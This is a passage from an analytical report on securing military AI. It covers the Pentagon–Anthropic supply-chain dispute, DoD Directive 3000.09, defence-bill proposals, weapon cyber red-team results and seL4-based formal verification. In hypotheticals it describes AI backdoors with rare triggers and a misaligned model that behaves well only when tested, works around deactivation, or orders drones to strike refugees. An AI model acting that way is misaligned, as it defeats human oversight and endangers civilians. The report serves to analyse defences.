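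This second argument is much better than the first. A static model on a network that its maker can't reach has no remote kill switch, but every replacement model gives the supplier another chance to insert a backdoor. Testing can't rule one out, since random tests would probably miss a rare trigger. Amodei's assurances wouldn't help, because a dishonest supplier would give the same ones.

All of this applies to every AI company, and the department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its argument therefore rested on distrust of the company itself. Anthropic had criticized the department in the press and refused the contract terms, and the department argued that a company with such strong objections might one day act on them.

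Open refusal is weak evidence of secret sabotage, because a company that planned to corrupt its model would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet. For the same reason, the department can learn little about the software of Anthropic's competitors from their willingness to sign. The inference from refusal to sabotage does have some basis, since a supplier who thinks a use is gravely wrong has a motive for sabotage that an indifferent supplier lacks.

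### Two courts and two answers

On 27 August 2026 Lin struck down the designation under the first law, Section 3252 of Title 10. The law targets adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. She read it as covering secret acts and hacking, not a public argument over contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process.

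Lin thought the department's conduct contradicted its stated fear. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a risk. On 4 March, two days after his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government was also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, for sensitive work. Seeking a deal could be consistent with the department's fear if it would have removed the disagreement that worried the department, but that would make the designation look more like a bargaining tool than a defence against sabotage.

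The procedure was faulty too. Department rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters did not discuss any. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

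In April the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit had reached the opposite result on the other designation, which relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It declined to suspend that designation during the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a relatively limited financial risk to one company against court interference in how the department obtained AI during an active war.

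On 25 September the same court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions that the department considered necessary and within the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

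The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. Their outcomes also depended heavily on the standard of proof. Lin looked for a concrete reason to suspect sabotage and found none. The majority in Washington asked whether the department's fear was reasonable and gave more weight to its judgement on national security. The second standard is easy to meet for a device that nobody can fully inspect, because a buyer can always imagine a flaw that the tests missed.

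On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when the record of Congress's debates points to a different kind of threat. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that day that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

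The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. A government lawyer said in August that the Pentagon intended to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

### What the buyer could inspect

The Pentagon was better placed than Pakistan to rule out a remote switch. It could have engineers check where the model ran, who had access to it and what outside connections it had. These are ordinary questions about computer networks, and the answers effectively refuted the claim that Anthropic could turn Claude off during an operation. Pakistan would have had to look for the switch inside a device whose workings the Americans wanted to keep secret.

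Hidden flaws, however, were easier to find in a lock than in Claude. A lock has one small job and a limited number of parts, so a competent laboratory could learn a great deal by taking one apart. The Pentagon could give Claude as many prompts as it liked, but no one, including Anthropic, can fully read the numbers that make up the model to tell what it will do with the next one. Complete openness by the supplier would therefore have left some doubt about Claude, but not about a simple lock.

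Some measures would have reduced the doubt but not removed it. The department could have kept each approved version until a replacement had passed its own tests, and refused replacements it did not need. It could also have had a second company's model ready, and used a separately built program to limit what either model could do. If the model on the twenty drones came from an outside supplier, freezing the copy would prevent the supplier from changing it during the mission, and a separate limit on where the drones may fire would still hold if the copy was already bad. The department may have had good reasons to reject such measures, but none appear in the record Lin reviewed.

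None of these measures would have resolved the argument over the two restrictions, because it was not about hidden software. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and, like Ukraine in 1991, had no technical means to enforce them. The department could read them in the contract and decline to sign.

France avoided most of the problem by building its own safeguards with foreign advice. The Pentagon's equivalent would be to train its own models, which would be enormously expensive and require the same few experts that the companies employ. It would then not have to trust an outside supplier, but it would still have to find out whether its own training had produced the model it wanted.

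## The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

An American weapon that picks its own targets has to meet *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no matter who trained its model. The directive is the current version of a policy that the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. It does not ban such weapons. Most public argument about it concerns how far humans must be involved, but it also contains requirements on tampering, intrusion and interference, which make it a design standard against takeover.

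### What designers have to guard against

The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), explicitly addressed capture. It required designers to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or things commanders did not intend to attack, "or to loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties".

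The 2023 revision refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". This covers more, because an enemy who feeds a drone false positions interferes with it without directing it. The new text is narrower in another way. Designers must still minimise failures, but the glossary now explains this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An intruder who steals a drone and never fires it would not affect that measure.

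The glossary adds that minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". This is the always/never rule with a less strict "never". The Walske criteria set a numerical limit on the risk of nuclear accidents, but the directive gives no figure. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

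The directive requires hardware and software to have cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, which make equipment harder to open or alter. These protections must be appropriate to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could do. The directive refers to other Pentagon standards for the details.

Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. They must also test repeatedly for cyber weaknesses and analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The 2012 rules required this analysis only for behaviour caused by complex surroundings. The 2023 rules removed that limit, so the analysis must now also cover unanticipated behaviour that a model learned in training.

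After a weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes that call for more testing, and testers must check that updates have not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also confirm that developers can reprogram the AI quickly on new data. Quick reprogramming helps correct faults, but it also gives every such weapon a fast route for replacing its model, and the military has to protect that route as carefully as the weapon.

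Two requirements are relevant to a drone that has lost its radio link. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. (The 2012 text mentioned only time.) Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. As with pre-delegated authority, something other than the model needs to enforce limits like these. The directive does not specify what that should be, or require an off switch that works independently of the model.

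### Human judgement and human control

The directive's best-known requirement is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that no single level suits every weapon. It added that human judgement requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control. A commander who sends the twenty drones against armoured vehicles in one valley for one hour has exercised judgement in this sense, even if nobody sees the vehicles before the drones fire.

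Many campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It has no agreed definition either, but people who use it generally want somebody to understand the particular attack, to have the time and information to decide on it, and to be able to stop it. The commander in the valley example might well fail this test. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objected that the directive leaves the appropriate level of judgement unclear. Human Rights Watch (2023), which reviewed the text with the clinic, called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

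The American wording is practical for cases such as a ship under missile attack, which may have only seconds to respond and could be lost if an officer had to approve each shot. But the standard it sets varies with the weapon, so it is hard for any weapon to fail. The stricter phrase offers a later chance to catch a mistake, which helps resist takeover only if the person deciding has a source of information other than the suspect model.

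Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", and it allows autonomous weapons to act "without further intervention by an operator" once activated.

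International texts are weaker still. In 2019 the states in the UN talks adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states developing such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons, but they need not act on any of these. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States led and more than fifty states have endorsed, goes a little further by calling for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no means of checking compliance.

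No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The UN talks work by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The expert group's mandate was to develop elements of a possible instrument and report to a review conference due in November 2026. The Harvard clinic noted in 2023 that the United States, Russia, China and several other states investing in these weapons had consistently resisted negotiating a binding instrument.

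### Senior review and the waiver

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons at each of two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Before development, they check the design and the test plans. Before fielding, they check that protections against tampering and intrusion are in place, that testing has covered possible enemy action, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in data or use that could cause failures.

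Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The twenty drones would be exempt if pilots chose each vehicle for them to attack, but would need the review if they chose the vehicles themselves. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. In 2023 the department extended this exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

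The 2012 text also prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking targets after losing communications, unless an authorised human had already chosen those targets. The 2023 text omits this rule. The omission has a limited effect, because a drone meant to choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode and so comes under the senior review. But officials can now approve such a design, which the 2012 rule prohibited.

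A changed weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" enough to fall outside the earlier approval. But the nuclear rule requires a new certificate after any significant change. It is hard to say whether a retrained model differs "substantially" from the old one, because brief retraining may change a few important behaviours and leave the rest unchanged.

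In cases of urgent military need, any one of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version dropped that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. A waiver removes the check by senior officials on whether a programme has followed the rules on design and testing, but those rules still apply.

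Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Nobody may have proposed such a weapon in seven years, or programme managers may have kept their designs inside the exemptions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the 2023 revision. Outsiders do not know how many weapons officials have approved, rejected or waived through, so they cannot judge whether the review has ever kept a vulnerable weapon out of service.

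### The older precepts for unmanned vehicles

The department had written more concrete advice several years before the directive. Its *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) gave programme managers a list of safety precepts, written mostly for remotely operated vehicles. Several of the precepts closely resemble nuclear safeguards.

| Precept for unmanned vehicles | Nuclear safeguard it resembles | Main difference |
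|---|---|---|
| Obey only valid commands from the authorised controller | Permissive action link | A PAL blocks arming or launch; a vehicle takes many kinds of command |
| Fire only after two separate valid messages in the right order, neither of them from the vehicle itself | The unique signal that a human enters and the warhead may not store | The warhead's signal guards against accidents and is not secret |
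| Keep power away from weapons until as late as practical | Strong links that isolate the firing system | Software on the vehicle may control the power |
| Go to a predetermined state if the command link fails | A locked warhead stays locked without its code | The predetermined state may let the mission continue |
| Let an authorised person abort and make the vehicle safe | Command disablement | The order to abort needs a working link |
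| Limit safety-critical software to the functions it needs | Small, self-contained modules | A large AI model has many abilities its task does not need |
| Avoid single faults and shared causes of serious accidents | A second strong link that needs a different signal | All twenty drones run the same model |

The precept about two messages offers the most protection against rogue software, because a vehicle that follows it cannot decide to fire by itself. The designers of nuclear warheads also tried to keep the decision outside the machine. The two messages must result from separate actions by whoever has authority, but one operator might perform both actions, so the precept is weaker than the two-person rule.

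This precept is also the hardest for an autonomous weapon to follow. If the drones are to choose targets after losing contact, both messages have to arrive before the drones have found anything to attack. The operator would therefore authorise a whole mission rather than a single shot, and the model would determine what to attack. Directive 3000.09 allows this and relies on testing and senior review to make it safe.

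### Would the drones comply?

Every part of these rules helps guard against an intruder who tries to send orders to the twenty drones. Cybersecurity should keep the intruder off the network, anti-tamper measures should protect the equipment, and the drones should reject commands without valid credentials. The rules were strongest against this kind of attack from the start, and the Pentagon has long experience with it.

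The rules also cover the supplier's employee who alters the recognition model, though less effectively. The directive's glossary lists enemy "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the causes of failure, so designers have a duty to reduce that risk. They show that they have done so mainly through testing. As calculated earlier, millions of random tests can easily miss a rare trigger, so a design could comply with every paragraph of the directive and still contain the backdoor.

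A misaligned model is harder to classify. It fits the broad definition of failure, which includes any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. But these provisions are based on the assumption that the malfunction will be visible. They include no guidance for testers on a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, or one that works around an order to deactivate.

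Now suppose the bad model runs in the command network rather than on the drones. The military has given the model credentials so that it can pass orders quickly, and the model orders all twenty drones to attack a convoy of refugees. Each drone checks the order and finds it valid. Under the precept on valid commands, the drones have behaved correctly. The directive's language about unauthorised parties does not clearly apply, because the military authorised the model to send orders.

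Requiring two messages from people would stop the network model from acting alone, although the model might still mislead the officer who sends them. A separate limit on where the drones may fire would help more, if the model could not change it.

The directive would probably not apply to the network model. The 2023 version excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that recommends targets or passes orders to many weapons seems to be excluded, unless it counts as part of one of those weapons. American forces already use AI far more for these tasks than in autonomous weapons, so the directive leaves out much of the software that could turn weapons against the wrong people.

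### The 2026 argument over definitions

NOTUS describes one way an attack can go wrong before any weapon is involved. Early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The account does not show that AI caused the error. But a directive about weapons would barely have covered bad data in a target list, whether a person or an AI system had compiled it.

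Several writers want to change what the rules cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. The network model would then need the same scrutiny as the drone. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead. A paper from the Pentagon's Institute for National Strategic Studies calls the directive necessary but insufficient in scope and depth for current AI.

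If the wider definition required three senior officials to approve every tool in the kill chain, including Maven, they would either delay useful software or sign approvals without reading them. A narrower rule could apply only to software that can issue an order to a weapon, or whose output a commander cannot independently check. It would cover the network model in the drone example without covering every database.

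President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires a review every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one available to the public.

The memorandum indicates what an update might contain. It calls for AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition comes closer to addressing misalignment than the language about unauthorised parties, because it applies whoever or whatever caused the problem. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security and plans for an AI test range.

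Another passage, which reflects the dispute with Anthropic, requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the remote kill switch, but it would not stop a poisoned replacement model, because the government would know about and approve the replacement. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

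Democrats in Congress feared that the revision would weaken the rules. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth asking what the department was considering, and told NOTUS that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He thought the military would want reliable weapons in any case, but saw a chance for Congress to write the human role into law.

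### Proposals for the fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time, but a law would be harder to change. In March, the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) proposed banning three military uses of AI, including using it to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. According to Just Security, five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June, before the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its version of the annual defence bill.

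The committee's text draws mainly on a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The text would write the directive's review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but add specific duties. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop, and have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

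For the drones, the central record of incidents may be the most useful of these. A single unit that sees a drone turn towards the wrong vehicle may blame the weather, but if five units report the same thing, investigators have reason to suspect the shared model. Manual control would help against a misaligned model as long as the link worked and manual commands did not pass through the model. Records of target selection are useful if a separate component makes them, but a compromised model could write its own records to make a bad decision look reasonable.

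The committee assigned much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, which already has a large role under the directive. Liang reports that the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's proposed funding by two-thirds. Extra legal duties will not produce much extra testing if the office has too few people to do it.

An amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would put the directive into law. Because the directive permits autonomous weapons, the amendment would preserve the review of such weapons rather than prohibit them. Press accounts have exaggerated its effect. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes it as blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill despite his amendment, partly because of the bill's cost.

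The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it would do more to close the gap that the network model exposes. It would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". The two versions would work best combined, with the House's wider scope and the Senate's requirements for records and a means of stopping the system.

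According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the full Senate had not yet passed its committee's version. On 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include strong protections. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and negotiators could still drop any of these provisions.

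## Cyber tests of weapons and a helicopter built to withstand them

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to attack an autonomous weapon as an adaptive enemy would. Military red teams have attacked ordinary American weapons this way for years, and in the early tests they usually gained access. The best public record of those tests is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report drew on test reports from 2012 to 2017 and concluded that nearly all the major weapons tested in those years had weaknesses serious enough to threaten their missions.

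### What the testers could do

A two-person test team got into one weapon system in an hour and gained full control in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. A third made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The teams mostly used fairly simple tools. A Pentagon test official warned GAO not to give much weight to how fast the teams got in, since a determined enemy could spend months or years attacking a system.

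The operators often did not notice the test teams. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being noticed, as did another that was deliberately conspicuous. In one test the intrusion alarm detected the team, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. In another the operators saw their system go down but suspected nothing, because it often crashed for no apparent reason. If operators think a hijacked system is merely unreliable, they will do nothing to recover it.

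GAO blamed the Pentagon's priorities more than its engineers. Until about 2014 the department concentrated on protecting office networks and gave little attention to weapons. Under its main requirements policy, programmes did not have to make surviving a cyber attack an essential goal. Programme offices then tried to avoid cyber tests, arguing that they had no cyber requirements to meet. Officials told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

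Programmes did not always fix the flaws that testers found. An earlier assessment of one system had reported 20 flaws, and the programme had corrected only one when a test team used reported flaws to take control of the system. Programme officials blamed a contractor's error. Some delays were more justified. Officials in another programme were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months, and a bad fix could bring down an aircraft.

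These results come from weapons still in development, so their makers had a chance to correct the flaws before delivery. But the results probably understate the problem, since some programmes had not been tested and the tests did not cover the full range of threats. GAO thought the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of weapons designed without adequate attention to cyber attack.

### Better results and fewer testers

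The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), told Congress in its fiscal 2022 annual report that shortages of people and money limited how well red teams could imitate a hostile state. A year later, it reported that relatively simple attacks had critically disrupted missions.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found six of 12 systems survivable (50 per cent), up from 40 of 132 (30 per cent) over the previous nine years. With only 12 systems, a result at least this good would occur about one time in eight even if the true rate were still 30 per cent. Survivability also covers threats such as missiles and jamming, but the failures came mainly from cyber weaknesses.

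DOT&E also observed that red teams were finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. Better defences may explain this, but DOT&E says the red teams need more resources, and that shortage may account for some of the difficulty. Other teams tested the physical security of military sites nine times. At several sites they found weaknesses that would let an intruder in the building reach the computers.

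In May 2025, during the year that the report covers, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the test office. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing GAO, says that it cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The list of programmes that the office oversees also shrank, from 265 to 173. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the load rose from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six. (These figures leave out military staff.)

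GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) says the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded faults. The changes also make the annual reports harder to interpret, because a fall in reported flaws could mean either better weapons or fewer people looking for flaws.

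Late testing is another problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) cites new engines and cockpit displays for the B-52, which carries nuclear weapons. The programme plans to hold two key cyber tests after production starts, although Pentagon guidance recommended holding them during development, when there is still time and money to fix what they reveal. Programme officials say laboratory tests and 18 months of flight testing will reduce the technical risk before they modify the first production aircraft. In December 2025, GAO also found that the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely left out early and repeated testing.

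### Rebuilding the helicopter

Testing and patching is a slow way to secure a weapon whose design assumes that all its software is friendly. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, tried a different design in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter that all of them could use. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

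Boeing had designed the helicopter for safety rather than security. In 2013 a professional red team broke into the original version and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

The engineers assumed that some of the software would turn hostile, so they designed the system to keep such software from reaching the controls rather than trying to make all of it flawless. This depends on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which determines which programs may use which parts of the computer. They chose seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code that leaves most ordinary operating system functions to other programs. Because it keeps programs apart, seL4 can serve as a separation kernel, although it is more general than the standard kind.

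Designers divide the software into components, each with its own area of memory. The kernel holds a list of permissions for each component. Each permission covers a single object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and specifies what the component may do with it. A component cannot use anything for which it has no permission, so two components can communicate only if the designers gave them a channel, and only in the allowed directions.

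The quadcopter had the same basic two-computer layout as the helicopter. The flight computer read the sensors and controlled the motors. The mission computer ran the camera and communicated with the ground, so an attacker was more likely to get in through it. The engineers put the camera software and the wireless link inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running the ordinary Linux operating system, and treated everything in it as possibly hostile. A separate component held the cryptographic keys and checked every command from the ground. Only this component could pass messages towards the flight computer. Hostile camera software could send it pictures to transmit but could not steer the aircraft.

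This arrangement greatly reduces what the engineers have to trust. If the kernel keeps the components apart and the checking component works, it doesn't matter how many flaws the camera software has. But a real system contains tens of thousands of objects and permissions, and a mistake in setting them up could open a gap in the separation between components. The team therefore used a tool that generates the detailed settings from the designers' diagram, along with a proof that they match it.

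Boeing's own engineers, who were not specialists in mathematical proof, did most of the rebuilding. This matters because the armed forces will keep flying their existing aircraft for decades and can't redesign them all from scratch.

### What the proofs establish

Formal verification, or machine-checked proof, gives engineers their reason to trust the kernel. Researchers have proved several things about seL4.

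| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The kernel's code behaves only as its formal specification predicts |
| Authority confinement | No component ever gains more access than the designers' policy allows |
| Integrity | No component can change data that the policy does not let it change |
| Confidentiality | No component can learn about another without permission, except possibly through timing |
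| Correctness of the machine code | On one family of processors, the proofs also cover the instructions that the chip runs |

The integrity proof applies to whatever a hostile component does, including things no tester has thought of, so it avoids the weakness that random testing has against a saboteur.

But the proof shows only that the code meets its specification if certain assumptions hold, including that the processor works as its makers describe. The drone's designers also assumed that nobody could guess the keys, and they left radio jamming out of scope. The tools did not produce an overall proof that the aircraft was secure. Writing the assumptions down is useful because engineers then know where to concentrate their ordinary tests.

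The specification matters just as much. The checking component had to forward commands with valid authentication, so it would still meet its specification if it forwarded a harmful command from someone who had stolen the keys, or from the rogue model in the command network described earlier, which has valid credentials.

### The red team's second attempt

In the later trials, the red team started with control of part of the aircraft. *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group that developed seL4, says that in 2015 the quadcopter carried a Linux partition for the red team to attack. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says that the team had six weeks with the Little Bird and more access to its network than real attackers could expect. The team still could not break out of its partition. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, said that the team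 could not "disrupt the operation in any way".

In February 2017 Boeing repeated the experiment in the air with a safety pilot on board. Hostile software attacked the mission computer in flight, both from the camera and from a storage device that had supposedly been infected during maintenance. It compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls. DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2021, and the hackers there failed too, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), who led research on seL4.

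Most of these accounts come from people who built the system or paid for it. They are more convincing because a professional red team had taken over the same type of helicopter in 2013, before the rebuild. The proofs cover all attacks, including the many that the red team could not try in the trials, but they rest on assumptions about the hardware and the design. Six weeks of failed attacks on the real helicopter are some evidence that those assumptions were sound.

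The trials excluded jamming, and the helicopter was flying a route rather than choosing targets.

### A proof around the model

An AI model that recognises targets can run in a partition like the one that held the camera software. Collins Aerospace (2025) did something close to this under a later DARPA programme. Its engineers used a virtual machine on seL4 to run unmodified software that lets several drones plan a surveillance mission together. The kernel controlled everything that entered or left the virtual machine. The test was a simulation with real hardware in the loop, and the drones did not choose targets to attack.

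If each of the twenty drones described earlier kept its recognition model in such a partition, a sabotaged or misaligned model could not read the cryptographic keys or forge an order from the operator. If a separate component limited where and when the drone may fire, the model could not rewrite those limits. Engineers could prove this because they can state exactly who may send a message, where the boundary lies and when the permission ends.

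The designers cannot prove that the model identifies objects correctly, because they have no exact specification of a tank. If the model reports a bus as a tank, it uses the channel intended for reporting targets, and the kernel delivers the message unaltered. The bus is then safe only if it is outside the permitted area or if somebody with another source of information checks the target. Partitions therefore limit what a bad model can affect, but they do not correct its errors within those limits.

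Nuclear weapon designers had a similar reason for separating the lock from what it locks. The quadcopter's checking component follows two of the principles that Bellovin drew from their work. It is small and self-contained, and every command to the flight computer must pass through it.

The comparison with a warhead has limits. A warhead is not allowed to store the signal that shows human intent, but the quadcopter has to carry the keys it uses to check commands. Strong links physically isolate a warhead's firing system, while the compartments on the quadcopter's mission computer share a processor and rely on the kernel to keep them apart. The largest difference is that an autonomous drone still has to choose a target after it receives a valid order, using the component that nobody can verify, whereas a warhead makes no choice of target once the bomber crew has a valid order.

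### Proofs become cheaper

Cost has kept formal verification out of most weapons. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio was eight to one for CompCert, a verified program that translates source code into machine code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The part of the DARPA programme that covered the two aircraft cost $18 million over four and a half years, as Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* reported.

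AI is now reducing the labour of writing proofs. Galois, a software company that had worked on the helicopter, tried Anthropic's coding agent on proofs and found that it could complete many complex steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage it (*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*). Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make verification common. Proofs suit AI even though it sometimes makes things up, on this argument, because a small program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, and the AI tries again.

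Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* concludes from progress in mathematics that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of verifying software. It reports that within a year AI-assisted systems helped to solve long-standing problems set by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They also translated proofs that had won the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

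These examples don't show how much cheaper it would now be to verify a kernel like seL4. Mathematicians usually start with an exact statement to prove, while engineers first have to work out what a weapon's software should do. But even narrow proofs could help. GAO noted in 2018 that many weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws. Proving that one of these programs can never crash with a memory error, for example, would rule out a whole class of faults without describing everything the program does.

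Machine-checked proofs also help a buyer who distrusts its supplier. The Pentagon argued that it could not rule out a hidden fault in Claude. Even so, it could accept a proof written by Claude without trusting Claude, because the checker would reject a false proof whether the cause was sabotage, misalignment or an honest mistake. People would still have to read the specification to confirm that it describes what they want. If Claude had rewritten the software to make the proof work, they would also need to review the changes, because new code can satisfy the proved property while changing behavior that the property doesn't cover.

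### Testing AI on the battlefield

Testers still have to attack the model itself, because no proof covers its judgement. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that most published attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data. Those experiments provide little evidence of how well a fielded system would resist an enemy who has to work from a distance and in bad weather.

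DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team to assess autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that the team will combine specialists from several contractors and have to consider vehicles with more than one kind of sensor. A vehicle with two independent sensors may be harder to fool than one with a single camera, although the advantage shrinks if the same model processes data from both.

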